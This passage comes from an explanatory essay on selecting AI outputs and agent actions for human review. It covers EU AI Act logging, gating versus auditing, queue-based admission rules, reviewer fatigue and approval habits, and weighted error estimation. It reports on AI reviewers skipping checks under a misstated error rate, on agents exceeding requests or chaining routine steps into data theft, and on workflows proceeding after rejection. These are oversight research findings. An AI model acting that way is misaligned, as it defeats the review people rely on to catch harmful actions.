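The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires logs to be kept for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name, must keep the resulting logs for at least six months (Mishcon, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), as must deployers, the organisations that use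 the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially data-protection law, can change the period.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment
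- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that the Act's Annex I covers

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards for high-risk systems. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

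A log that meets these rules may still be useless as a pool. Article 12 requires a record of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. It doesn't explicitly require other systems to log the full text of every output. A recruitment system's log might record that the system rejected an applicant at 14:02 but not include enough for a reviewer to judge whether the rejection was right.

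The rules also do not permit an organisation to keep everything. Under the amended Act, EU data-protection law still applies to personal data. Organisations may use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions. They must delete that data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period has ended, whichever comes first. However, the EU's AI Office can order some companies to retain data that it needs to check their compliance. This power covers many systems built by the company that developed the underlying general-purpose model.

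A customer's demand for zero retention can often coexist with a six-month duty to keep logs, because the two can apply to different organisations. The AI company discards the prompts and outputs, while the business that uses the model keeps the logs on its own systems, so only that business can go back to old outputs. If it runs a high-risk system that produces 1,000 outputs a day and logs their full text, after six months it has about 180,000 outputs to search when someone discovers a new kind of fault. Their embeddings would take up about 0.7 GB.

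## Which outputs can wait for review, and what does waiting cost?

Storing an output lets people review it later, but by then, as with the refunds, it may have done its harm.

A gate is a review that must finish before the organisation releases an output or an AI agent carries out an action. An after-the-fact audit covers outputs already released and actions already taken. Gates favour stream-based selection because someone is waiting for the output, so the program has to decide quickly whether to send it for review. For an audit, the program can compare a day's or a week's outputs before choosing which ones to review, so it can use pool-based selection.

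### Which actions need a gate

A gate is easiest to justify for an action that would do serious harm if wrong and that nobody could undo. Such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls (single actions that AI agents take through other software) appeared irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is one example. At that rate, 1,000 tool calls would include about eight candidates for a gate, well within a budget of 50 reviews.

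However, a task can take many calls. If irreversible calls occurred at random, about a third of tasks with 50 calls would include at least one. Claude, the company's own model, also classified each call in isolation, so it may have missed some irreversible calls whose effects depend on what came before.

In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising web-browsing agents, developers mark each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs a person's approval, and scrolling never does. A language model decides whether actions marked "maybe", such as clicking a button, need approval.

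*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 agent tools into five levels of reversibility, but in its experiments with files, databases and browsers, recovery also depended on whether the software had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving that state before any destructive action. A saved copy can let reviewers audit an action afterwards instead of gating it, but only within the organisation's own systems, since reverting a local file doesn't retract a release (*When Agents Act Unwatched*, 2026).

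A gate based on reversibility need not interrupt people often. In 29 cases from recorded runs, Waghmare and Sufi could link an attack to a specific action. Their guard requested approval for that action in all 29 cases, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes data did so in 18. The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs.

Whether the action runs also has to depend on the reviewer's decision. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found four publicly available workflows that went ahead after a person had rejected the action.

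A gate delays correct outputs as well as wrong ones. If five of 50 held outputs are faulty, 45 customers wait unnecessarily. An audit delays nobody but leaves the five faulty outputs in use until someone reads them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a gate with no exceptions can become unsafe when delay is the greater risk, as it might be when an agent is trying to contain a security breach.

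### Holding, cancelling and reversing

Many outputs fall somewhere in between. The organisation can hold them briefly, release them provisionally, or release them normally and reverse mistakes later.

Holding outputs creates a small pool. Suppose the 1,000 outputs arrive evenly over a ten-hour day and reviewers can check five an hour. The program could hold each hour's 100 outputs, send the five with the highest scores to reviewers and release the rest, but this delays all 100 by half an hour on average. A threshold delays only the outputs it selects. With evenly spread scores and the updated threshold, the reviewed outputs also have a slightly higher total value over the day, 48.6 against 48.5, because the threshold doesn't have to pick exactly five every hour. Holding every output makes more sense for a team that has no past scores for setting a threshold.

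Provisional release gives people a chance to cancel. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests letting routine, reversible actions go ahead and making high-risk ones wait for approval. For medium-risk actions, it suggests notifying the user and allowing a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. That may be enough for a user who is watching the agent, but it is far too short for a review team with a queue.

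*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, turns this into a test: a review is too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone can still undo the action. Suppose a reviewer can handle six requests an hour on average and five arrive. Under the standard assumptions about random arrivals and review times, the average wait before the reviewer starts is

5 / (6 × (6 − 5)) hours = 50 minutes

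If the bank can recall a payment for only 30 minutes, about half of the requests will still be waiting when that time runs out. Sending four requests an hour instead of five cuts the average wait to 20 minutes. When no reviewer can review an action in time, *SARC* requires the system to treat it as denied.

Some people supervise agents by watching and interrupting them. Anthropic reports that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. But this kind of supervision needs a person at the screen, and an organisation that can review only one output in twenty doesn't have enough people for that.

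### How long to collect outputs

When outputs are already in use, collecting more of them before choosing which to review improves the selection but gives mistakes more time to do damage. Suppose that in the same ten-hour day, the team collects outputs for a fixed time, called the collection window, and then immediately reviews the highest-scoring 5%. Scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and each equals the value of reviewing that output on arrival. That value then falls every hour by a fixed percentage of the original, because a wrong answer keeps misleading people until someone corrects it.

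An output waits for half the window on average, so the day's total is

total = (sum of selected scores) × (1 − hourly loss × window / 2)

| Collection window | Total with no hourly loss | Total at 1% an hour | Total at 5% an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 47.6 | 47.6 | 47.4 |
| 24 minutes | 48.2 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| 1 hour | 48.5 | 48.3 | 47.3 |
| 5 hours | 48.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 |
| 10 hours | 48.7 | 46.3 | 36.5 |

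If a review loses no value by waiting, a full day's window is best, but it collects only 0.2 more than a one-hour window. If the review loses 1% of its value an hour, the best window is about an hour, and at 5% it is about 24 minutes. At that rate, waiting until evening loses about a quarter of the value. Real teams would lose more because they can't finish 50 reviews the moment the day ends.

The updated threshold yields 48.6 without a window, more than any window yields at either rate of loss. A team therefore has little reason to wait if it knows its score distribution, its scores are fixed, and a reviewer is free.

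Waiting helps more when verdicts change the scores. In the earlier example of the changed returns policy, pool-based review found all 40 wrong answers in the evening, while stream-based review missed about 20 because the problem was discovered only at midday. With a ten-hour day, the evening review leaves each wrong answer in use for five hours on average, or 200 hours in total. The stream-based review corrects the afternoon's wrong answers immediately but never corrects the morning's. If each of those would mislead a customer for two days, the total is 960 hours. If each would mislead a customer for only three hours, the total is 60 hours, against about 100 for the evening review. The two totals are equal when an uncorrected answer would mislead a customer for ten hours, the length of the day.

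A team that kept the morning's answers can do better than either method by going back to them at midday, which cuts the total to at most 50 hours.

### A queue with a stream at the door

Even an output that the program selects immediately has to wait if no reviewer is free. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model this for a social platform. Time runs in short periods, with at most one new post in each, and the system makes three decisions:

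- **Classification:** when a post arrives, the system keeps it on the platform or removes it.
- **Admission:** at the same moment, the system decides whether to put the post in a queue for human review.
- **Scheduling:** at the end of each period, the system picks the waiting post that reviewers should work on next.

The chance that reviewers finish that post within the period depends on how many are working and how long such posts take. When they review it, they see how harmful it really is and reverse the system's decision if it was wrong. Until then the decision stands. A post that the system keeps up while it awaits review is a provisional release, and a removed post is in effect waiting at a gate.

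Whether to admit a post for review is a stream decision, because a post that the system turns away on arrival never gets a review. Scheduling the admitted posts is then a pool decision, because reviewers can take any waiting post and the others remain available. Better scheduling can't make up for a bad admission rule, because reviewers can choose only from posts the system has admitted.

Each post has a type, which stands for everything the AI can observe about it, and a lifetime ℓ, the number of periods in which people view it. In each of those periods a visible post has a cost *c*, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is beneficial. The AI knows only how *c* varies within the type. Without a review, the expected loss per period is

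*r* = min(E[max(*c*, 0)], E[max(−*c*, 0)])

E means the average over posts of that type. The first term is the harm from keeping them all, and the second is the benefit lost by removing them all. Suppose *c* is 1 for 30% of posts and −1 for the rest. The system should then keep them, and *r* is 0.3. With a lifetime of 100 periods, the average loss is 30 for a post that nobody reviews and 3 for one reviewed after ten periods.

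Lykouris and Weng point out that the posts most worth reviewing aren't always the borderline ones. If *c* is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the average is zero and *r* is 0.5. If *c* is 10 for one post in ten and −3 for the others, the average is −1.7, so keeping the posts is clearly right, but *r* is 1. Reviewing a post of the second type is worth twice as much because the rare mistakes do so much harm.

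### Admitting a post when it is worth the congestion

Their rule, called BACID, admits a post if

β × *r* × ℓ ≥ *Q*

where *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The left side is the loss that a review could avoid, multiplied by a scaling factor β. The right side stands for the congestion that the post would add, since a longer queue means longer waits. Lykouris and Weng set β to 1/√(*K*ℓ), where *K* is the number of types and ℓ here is the longest lifetime of any type.

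With one type, *r* = 0.3 and a lifetime of 100, β is 0.1, so the system admits a post if no more than three are waiting. Increasing the lifetime a hundredfold, to 10,000, raises that limit only tenfold, to 30.

To schedule reviews, the system multiplies the length of each type's queue by the speed at which reviewers handle that type, then picks the oldest post from the type with the highest result. Types of post that could do more harm can build up longer queues, so reviewers turn to them more often, even though the system doesn't rank the waiting posts by harm.

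Lykouris and Weng measure regret as the average loss per period beyond that of an idealised benchmark, which has the same reviewers but plans around average arrivals and carries out its reviews without delay. In their example, one post arrives in every period and reviewers can handle half of the posts, so the benchmark loses *r*ℓ/2 per period.

Relying only on the AI loses *r*ℓ, so its regret is *r*ℓ/2. If every post instead goes to human reviewers, oldest first, the queue keeps growing until they reach each post only after people have stopped viewing it. Lykouris and Weng prove that the regret is then at least *r*ℓ/6 over a long enough stream. The regret of both policies can therefore grow in proportion to a post's lifetime.

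The bound on BACID's regret grows with the square root of the post lifetime ℓ. With one type of post and steady arrivals, and ignoring constants, the extra loss is at most 1/β from posts that get no review and at most βℓ from waiting. A larger β admits more posts to review, which lowers the first loss and raises the second. Both bounds equal √ℓ when β = 1/√ℓ. If lifetimes become 100 times as long, the bound on regret grows tenfold, whereas the regret of the AI-only policy grows a hundredfold.

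No deterministic rule based on queue length can improve on this growth. In an example where arrivals exactly match capacity, every such rule has a regret of at least √ℓ/6.

### Why fixed thresholds fail

A fixed threshold treats a given type of post the same way however many posts are waiting. Suppose it sends five posts an hour to a team that can review eight an hour by day and two by night, in twelve-hour shifts. Capacity matches demand on average, but by morning 36 posts are waiting. If reviewers take the oldest first, a post that joins the queue at that point waits four and a half hours, and the backlog lasts until evening. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that a limit on reviewers' hours protects them from overload but can let the backlog, and therefore the delay, grow without bound.

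Lykouris and Weng's main simulation ran for 500,000 periods with two types of post. Nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods, then two for the next 1,000, and the pattern repeated. BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while five other policies had much higher regret. When post lifetimes were raised from 50 periods to 500, the other policies' regret generally grew in proportion.

One of these policies did adjust its admissions to expected arrivals and staffing, but like a review plan fixed in advance, it ignored the actual queue. The result makes BACID look a little too good, because the test used the weakest benchmark in the paper, which couldn't hold posts that arrived in an understaffed period for later reviewers.

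Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, reach a similar rule from a model in which the AI's reliability also changes. The system should send a case to a person if

expected cost of the AI's error ≥ cost of a review + future cost of a longer queue

The threshold therefore rises as the backlog grows. It falls when drift makes the AI less reliable, if the immediate risk of errors grows by more than the harm from congestion. *Queue & AI* (2026) also finds that when reviewers' attention is scarce, the best rule lets more low- and medium-risk work through unchecked.

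In Wang and Rachev's simulation, the average cost was 58.37 with a fixed threshold, 27.00 with one that responded to the queue, and 26.05 with one that also responded to drift. These figures probably exaggerate the advantage of adjusting the threshold. With the fixed threshold, an average of only 0.22 cases were waiting or under review, so the five reviewers were idle more than 95% of the time. Wang and Rachev blame its poor result partly on long queues, but the problem seems to be that it sent too few cases to reviewers. A lower fixed threshold would surely have done better.

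Changing the threshold can't make up for a lasting shortage of reviewers. Wang and Rachev prove that if the cases too risky to automate exceed what the team can handle, every policy either lets the queue grow without limit or breaks the safety standard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

### A reserved place for posts that teach the classifier

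BACID requires an estimate of how harmful each type of post tends to be. If this estimate has to come from reviews, a common approach is optimism, which means using the highest value of *r* consistent with the data. Posts of poorly understood types then look worth reviewing, and the reviews correct the estimate.

Lykouris and Weng show how this can fail. In their example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the system starts with no data on videos. People view a video for only a fraction of the time they view a text post, so even under the most optimistic estimate, a video is less worth reviewing than a text post. The text queue is always longer, and reviewers never get to a video. With no reviews, the estimated average cost of a video stays at zero, and the system keeps every video.

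The rule fails because it ignores what reviewing a video would teach the classifier about later videos. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a separate queue that holds one post, and reviewers always handle that post first. A post can enter if the queue is empty and the data leave real doubt about whether to keep or remove posts of its type.

One place is enough because each review reduces the doubt. The number of posts that use it grows only logarithmically with the number of periods, so it takes up a shrinking share of the reviewers' time.

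In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the optimistic rule selected no videos for review, while the version with a reserved place soon learned that most videos were harmful. The difference in regret was largest when videos had moderately long lifetimes. When lifetimes were very short, mistakes about videos added little regret, and when they were long enough, the optimistic rule selected some videos for review even without a reserved place.

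Keeping a separate queue and estimate for each type becomes impractical when there are thousands of types. Another version of the rule groups types that take about the same time to review. It also describes posts by shared features, so reviewing one type gives information about similar ones.

### What carries over to AI agents

A team that reviews AI outputs can use the same basic rule, with ℓ as the time a wrong output stays in use. It can let the queue for each kind of output grow in proportion to what a review would save, and keep one place for kinds that its monitor can't yet assess. The team doesn't have to forecast arrivals or staffing, because the queue reflects both.

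The model fits agents less well because it assigns a value to each post separately. An agent might open a customer list, compress it and upload the file to an outside address. Each step could be routine, but together they could be data theft. An admission rule that scores steps one at a time may admit none of the three for review. The program would have to score the whole sequence and keep earlier steps available, so admission would be less purely a stream decision.

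Harm can also grow faster than it does in the model, where a harmful post does the same amount of harm in every period. An agent may base its next 20 steps on a wrong one, and Waghmare and Sufi's experiments suggest that later changes can make recovery harder. Pausing the agent during the wait prevents this but delays its work.

The model also assumes that a review ends the harm, but deleting a database without a backup does all its harm at once. Queuing an action like that for review helps only if the agent waits for the reviewer's decision before acting.

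Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right, but real reviewers make mistakes and, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) stresses, tire as more cases reach them. Admitting one more output for review may therefore do more harm than the length of the queue suggests.

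## How does the way outputs are selected affect the reviewer?

A reviewer's accuracy, and the time each request takes, depend partly on how outputs are selected. People miss more faults when faults are rare, they may pay less attention as requests pile up, and a request that interrupts other work takes more time than the review itself. The calculations so far have mostly left out these effects. As is usual in active learning, they treat the reviewer as a reliable source of answers at a fixed price.

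### Rare faults are easier to miss

Some of the best evidence comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half of the 100 showed cancer, but only about 1% of all the cases the radiologists read did. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

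The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made the radiologists less motivated. But it may also have made them more willing to call a mammogram suspicious, since a false alarm in the laboratory didn't send a healthy woman for further tests.

Other search experiments have found similar results. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people looked for targets such as weapons in bag X-rays. When targets were rare, people were more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but were not significantly worse at telling targets from other things. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can be a sign of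 publication bias.

A score that fills the reviewer's batch with likely faults should reduce this reluctance. Suppose ten of the day's 1,000 outputs are faulty. A random batch of 50 would contain one faulty output every other day on average, while a good score might get eight of the ten into the batch, making 16% of it faulty. If the reviewer missed 30% of these, as the radiologists did in the clinic, the day's reviews would catch 5.6 faults. At the laboratory miss rate of 12%, they would catch 7.0. The extra 1.4 faults are useful, but this gain is much smaller than the gain from getting eight faults into the batch. A batch with more faults may also lead the reviewer to raise more false alarms. The radiologists raised them on 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, although that difference could be chance.

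Getting the same benefit without changing the mix is hard. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of searching in which targets were common, with feedback, helped people find rare targets, and these bursts also increased false alarms. Planting known faults among the cases is another possible remedy, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it led to no more detections than having two people screen each case.

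The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every case whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find. A review tool that marks every correct approval with a green tick might therefore make reviewers less willing to flag the next fault.

Without feedback, people who sort items into categories can make the opposite error. Caruso and colleagues explain that when one category becomes rare, people may start to include milder cases in it. Judging whether an AI answer is acceptable may be more like this than like finding a weapon in a bag, so reviewers who seldom see a serious fault could start flagging trivial ones. None of these experiments used AI outputs, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

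A batch can also contain many faults of one kind and few of another. *How did I miss that?* reports an experiment in which twelve people searched for particular items and broader categories at the same time. When only a fifth of the targets came from the broader categories, people missed 37.5% of those and 5% of the others. When the two kinds were equally common, they missed 23% and 9%, so the broader targets were harder to find even when they were not rare, but rarity widened the gap. In Park and colleagues' test, ranking by review value found nearly all the changed numbers but no overstated scopes. A reviewer who reads such a batch every day may get good at spotting wrong numbers but overlook an overstated claim in the same answer.

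### Attention over a long session

In the classic experiments on sustained attention, in 1948, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. They began to miss more jumps after about half an hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Researchers still disagree about whether people become less able to recognise the signal, become more reluctant to report it, or stop watching.

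*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study of real work, found no such decline. It analysed how 360 experts in England read the mammograms of more than a million women. The experts' rate of cancer detection didn't change over 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and they raised fewer false alarms. In part of the data, two experts read each batch in opposite orders and the recall rate fell for both, so easier cases at the end can't explain the fall.

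Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also describe a Norwegian study of 610,104 women in which, over the first 100 cases, the number of cancers detected fell by about 5% and the number of false alarms by 19%.

Mackworth's observers faced a stream, because they couldn't control when a signal appeared or go back to one they had missed. The screening experts had something closer to a pool, since they worked at their own pace and took breaks when they wanted. That may be why their performance held up, though they were also trained specialists working on real patients' cases. Half of their cases took 36 seconds or less, so the result may not apply to a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on each agent trace.

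### A simulated reviewer who tires

Emre Turan, who wrote *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens if attention does fall with load. An AI agent proposes 125 actions, such as installing software or deleting files. An automatic guard gives each a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a reviewer. Turan labelled the actions by hand and judged that 83 of them needed approval or should never run. The simulation counts these as dangerous. The chance that the reviewer judges an escalated action correctly is

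reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *L* − *C*))

where *L* is the number of actions escalated so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, is right half the time on the 50th, and is right only a fifth of the time from the 65th onward.

The fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated 64% of all actions: 42%, compared with 57% when it escalated everything. With a capacity of 50, the best rate was 72%, which let 22% of dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when the guard escalated everything. Escalating less lets dangerous actions run without review, while escalating more adds harmless actions to the reviewer's load, so some dangerous ones reach a reviewer who is already tired.

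Turan's simulation had no human reviewers, so the capacity, the rate of decline and the floor are all assumptions. The simulation shows that if reviewers tire in roughly this way, sending them everything can be worse than sending them less. It provides no evidence that reviewers do tire this way, or that 64% is a good target for anyone.

The formula also implies that order matters. This favours a pool, because a program can sort it before the reviewer starts, whereas a stream-based reviewer sees actions in the order the agent proposes them. If the reviewer received all 125 actions but took the 83 dangerous ones first, the formula predicts that about 37% of the dangerous ones would get through, fewer than at the best escalation rate in the simulation. No real score could sort the actions that well, but any score better than chance would help.

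Even when a reviewer is fresh, there may be no single right answer. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. These reviewers were simulated, but real teams probably also differ in how much risk they accept.

### What people do with agents' permission requests

Coding agents often ask the user's permission before they act, which gives their developers a lot of data on stream-based review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

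A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI reports that the automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves around 99% of the requests it handles. (With that reviewer switched on, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often.)

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

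The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, but in the measurements, even the testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it about five times in six. If real users behave like this, sending them fewer requests would help but wouldn't solve most of the problem.

Tiredness may not explain the later decline either. A tester who has approved 50 harmless requests has also learned that dangerous ones are rare. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, and if it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Its automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, and the article announces that this reviewer is becoming the default.

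For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, so awareness of the danger doesn't seem to be enough to ensure close review.

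An agent's requests for approval can be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

In adaptive selection, a monitor that learns from approvals given without thought will give low scores to the actions that people failed to check. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

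Reducing the number of requests doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower in this group. People in this group had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. The designs differed in several ways, so the smaller number of requests may not have caused the worse result. But people still approved many excessive actions, even though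 18 requests is a light load.

### AI reviewers and the error rate they expect

AI models now do some reviewing, and they can also check less when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this on one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with no human reviewers, so it isn't evidence about how people behave.

The model reviewed short financial briefs containing nine figures and could look up each figure in the company's filings. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures takes 27 minutes, so it saves time on average when the chance of an error in the brief is above 27/600, or 4.5%. When the stated error rate was 2%, the model checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5% it checked every figure in about half of the reviews, and from 10% upward it always did. It rarely checked only some of the figures.

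Lijo then told the model that 3% of briefs contained an error when the true rate was 30%. The model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of the briefs. When the model had the true rate, no wrong figure got through. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference.

An organisation could make this mistake by accident. If 1% of all outputs but 16% of the selected batch are faulty, an AI reviewer with these costs should check the whole batch. If its instructions give the 1% figure, it will probably check nothing. The relevant figure is the error rate among the outputs that reach the reviewer.

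### Batches, bursts and context

Stream-based sampling can also raise the share of real faults that reviewers see. If scores are fixed, a good threshold selects almost the same outputs as ranking the pool in the evening, so reviewers see about the same mix. Permission requests contain few real problems because agents ask about so many routine actions, not because the requests arrive one at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2025 study in which targeted escalation detected more than blanket oversight at the same rate of false alarms.

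The regimes differ more in how the work arrives. An evening pool gives the team 50 outputs every day. A threshold of 0.95 sends an average of five an hour over a ten-hour day, but on about half of all days at least one hour brings nine or more, even when outputs arrive evenly. Reviewers then have to hurry or let the queue grow. However, a pool still sends 50 outputs on a day with only two faults, so reviewers get used to finding almost nothing, while a fixed threshold may send fewer.

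Interruptions take up time that a count of reviews leaves out. If a reviewer needs five minutes to get back into other work after each interruption, fifty separate requests add 250 minutes a day to the time spent reviewing, while five sittings of ten add 25. The five-minute figure is hypothetical, but the screening data suggest that starting again does take time. The experts spent an average of 73.7 seconds on a case at the start of a session and 60.6 seconds on the hundredth. Some of that speedup may come from searching each image less thoroughly, so it may not all be a saving.

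A stream's one real advantage for the reviewer is context. When an agent asks permission mid-task, the user usually knows what the task is. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners judge a request partly by whether it fits the task and by the agent's environment. Someone who reviews the same action in an evening batch has to work out that context from the log.

Showing several steps together may supply some of that context. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Users probably rejected many of those plans only because they wanted a different approach, but they must at least have read them. A program that selects from a pool could show each flagged action with the user's request and the surrounding steps, though the reviewer would then have more to read.

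## Can selected reviews still measure the error rate and reveal what the score misses?

Selected reviews can still measure the error rate of all outputs if every output has a known, nonzero chance of being reviewed, which rules out reviewing only the riskiest ones.

Over ten days, the organisation in the running example produces 10,000 outputs and can review 500. Suppose 9,000 of them each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the other 1,000 each have a 30% chance. The overall error rate is then 3.9%. If the team reviews the 500 riskiest outputs, all 500 come from the 30% group, and about 150 are wrong.

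Finding those errors is useful, but the reviews don't cover the low-risk outputs. If 5% of those outputs were wrong instead of 1%, the overall error rate would be 7.5%, but the results of the 500 reviews would be the same.

### Weighting each review

The team can still estimate the error rate from selected reviews if it chooses outputs at random, with unequal chances, and then weights the results. When outputs each have a 20% chance of review, the team reviews about one in five of them, so each reviewed output should count as five.

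Suppose each risky output has a 20% chance of being reviewed and each of the others has a 1 in 30 chance. On average, reviewers check 200 risky outputs and find 60 errors, and check 300 of the others and find three. The raw error rate among the reviewed outputs is 12.6%, more than three times the true rate. Weighting each error by the inverse of its output's chance of review gives 60 × 5 + 3 × 30 = 390 errors in 10,000 outputs, or 3.9%. If 5% of the low-risk outputs were wrong, reviewers would find about 15 errors there instead of three, and the estimate would rise to 7.5%.

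### Adding the model's predictions

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also use a model's prediction for every output, including those that nobody reviews. Applied to an error rate, their estimate is

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ [*f* + (*y* − *f*) × *ξ*/*π*]

The sum runs over all *n* outputs. For each output, *f* is the predicted chance that it is wrong, *y* is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if not, *ξ* is 1 if the team reviews it and 0 if not, and *π* is its sampling probability. Every output contributes its prediction, and a reviewed output also contributes a correction, which is the verdict minus the prediction. Dividing the correction by *π* scales it up to account for similar outputs that nobody reviewed.

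An output with *f* = 0.30 and *π* = 0.20 contributes 0.30 if nobody reviews it, 3.80 if a reviewer finds it wrong, and −1.20 if a reviewer finds it right. Its average contribution is correct in both cases: 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 3.80 = 1 if the output is wrong, and 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 1.20 = 0 if it is right. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the predictions are bad.

Bad predictions do make it less precise. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

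variance = (1/*n*) × (Var(*y*) + E[(*y* − *f*)² × (1/*π* − 1)])

Var(*y*) is the variation in the verdicts. It would remain even if the team reviewed everything, because 10,000 outputs are only a sample of what the system might produce. E stands for the average over outputs. For each output, the squared error of the prediction, (*y* − *f*)², is multiplied by (1/*π* − 1), which is 0 if the output is certain to be reviewed, 19 if the probability is 5%, and 99 if it is 1%. The largest terms therefore come from confident but wrong predictions about outputs with little chance of review.

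Slightly raising *π* for one output lowers the variance in proportion to the expected squared error divided by *π*². The best use of the budget makes this gain equal for all outputs, so *π* should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared error. If the prediction equals the true chance of error *p*, that square root is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In the example, this is about 0.10 for the low-risk outputs and 0.46 for the risky ones. A risky output should therefore be about 4.6 times as likely to get a review, even though it is 30 times as likely to be wrong.

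For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès use a simpler rule in practice. They make the selection probability proportional to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, and mix in some plain random selection. The table compares these choices for the 10,000 outputs, assuming that the model's probabilities are correct.

| Selection | Reviews of risky outputs | Reviews of other outputs | Standard error (points) | Equivalent plain random reviews |
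|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, without predictions | 50 | 450 | 0.87 | 500 |
| Random, with predictions | 50 | 450 | 0.78 | 620 |
| Proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), with predictions | 169 | 331 | 0.61 | 1,000 |
| Proportional to the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, with predictions | 385 | 115 | 0.87 | 500 |
| Equal mix of the simpler rule and random selection, with predictions | 217 | 283 | 0.62 | 970 |

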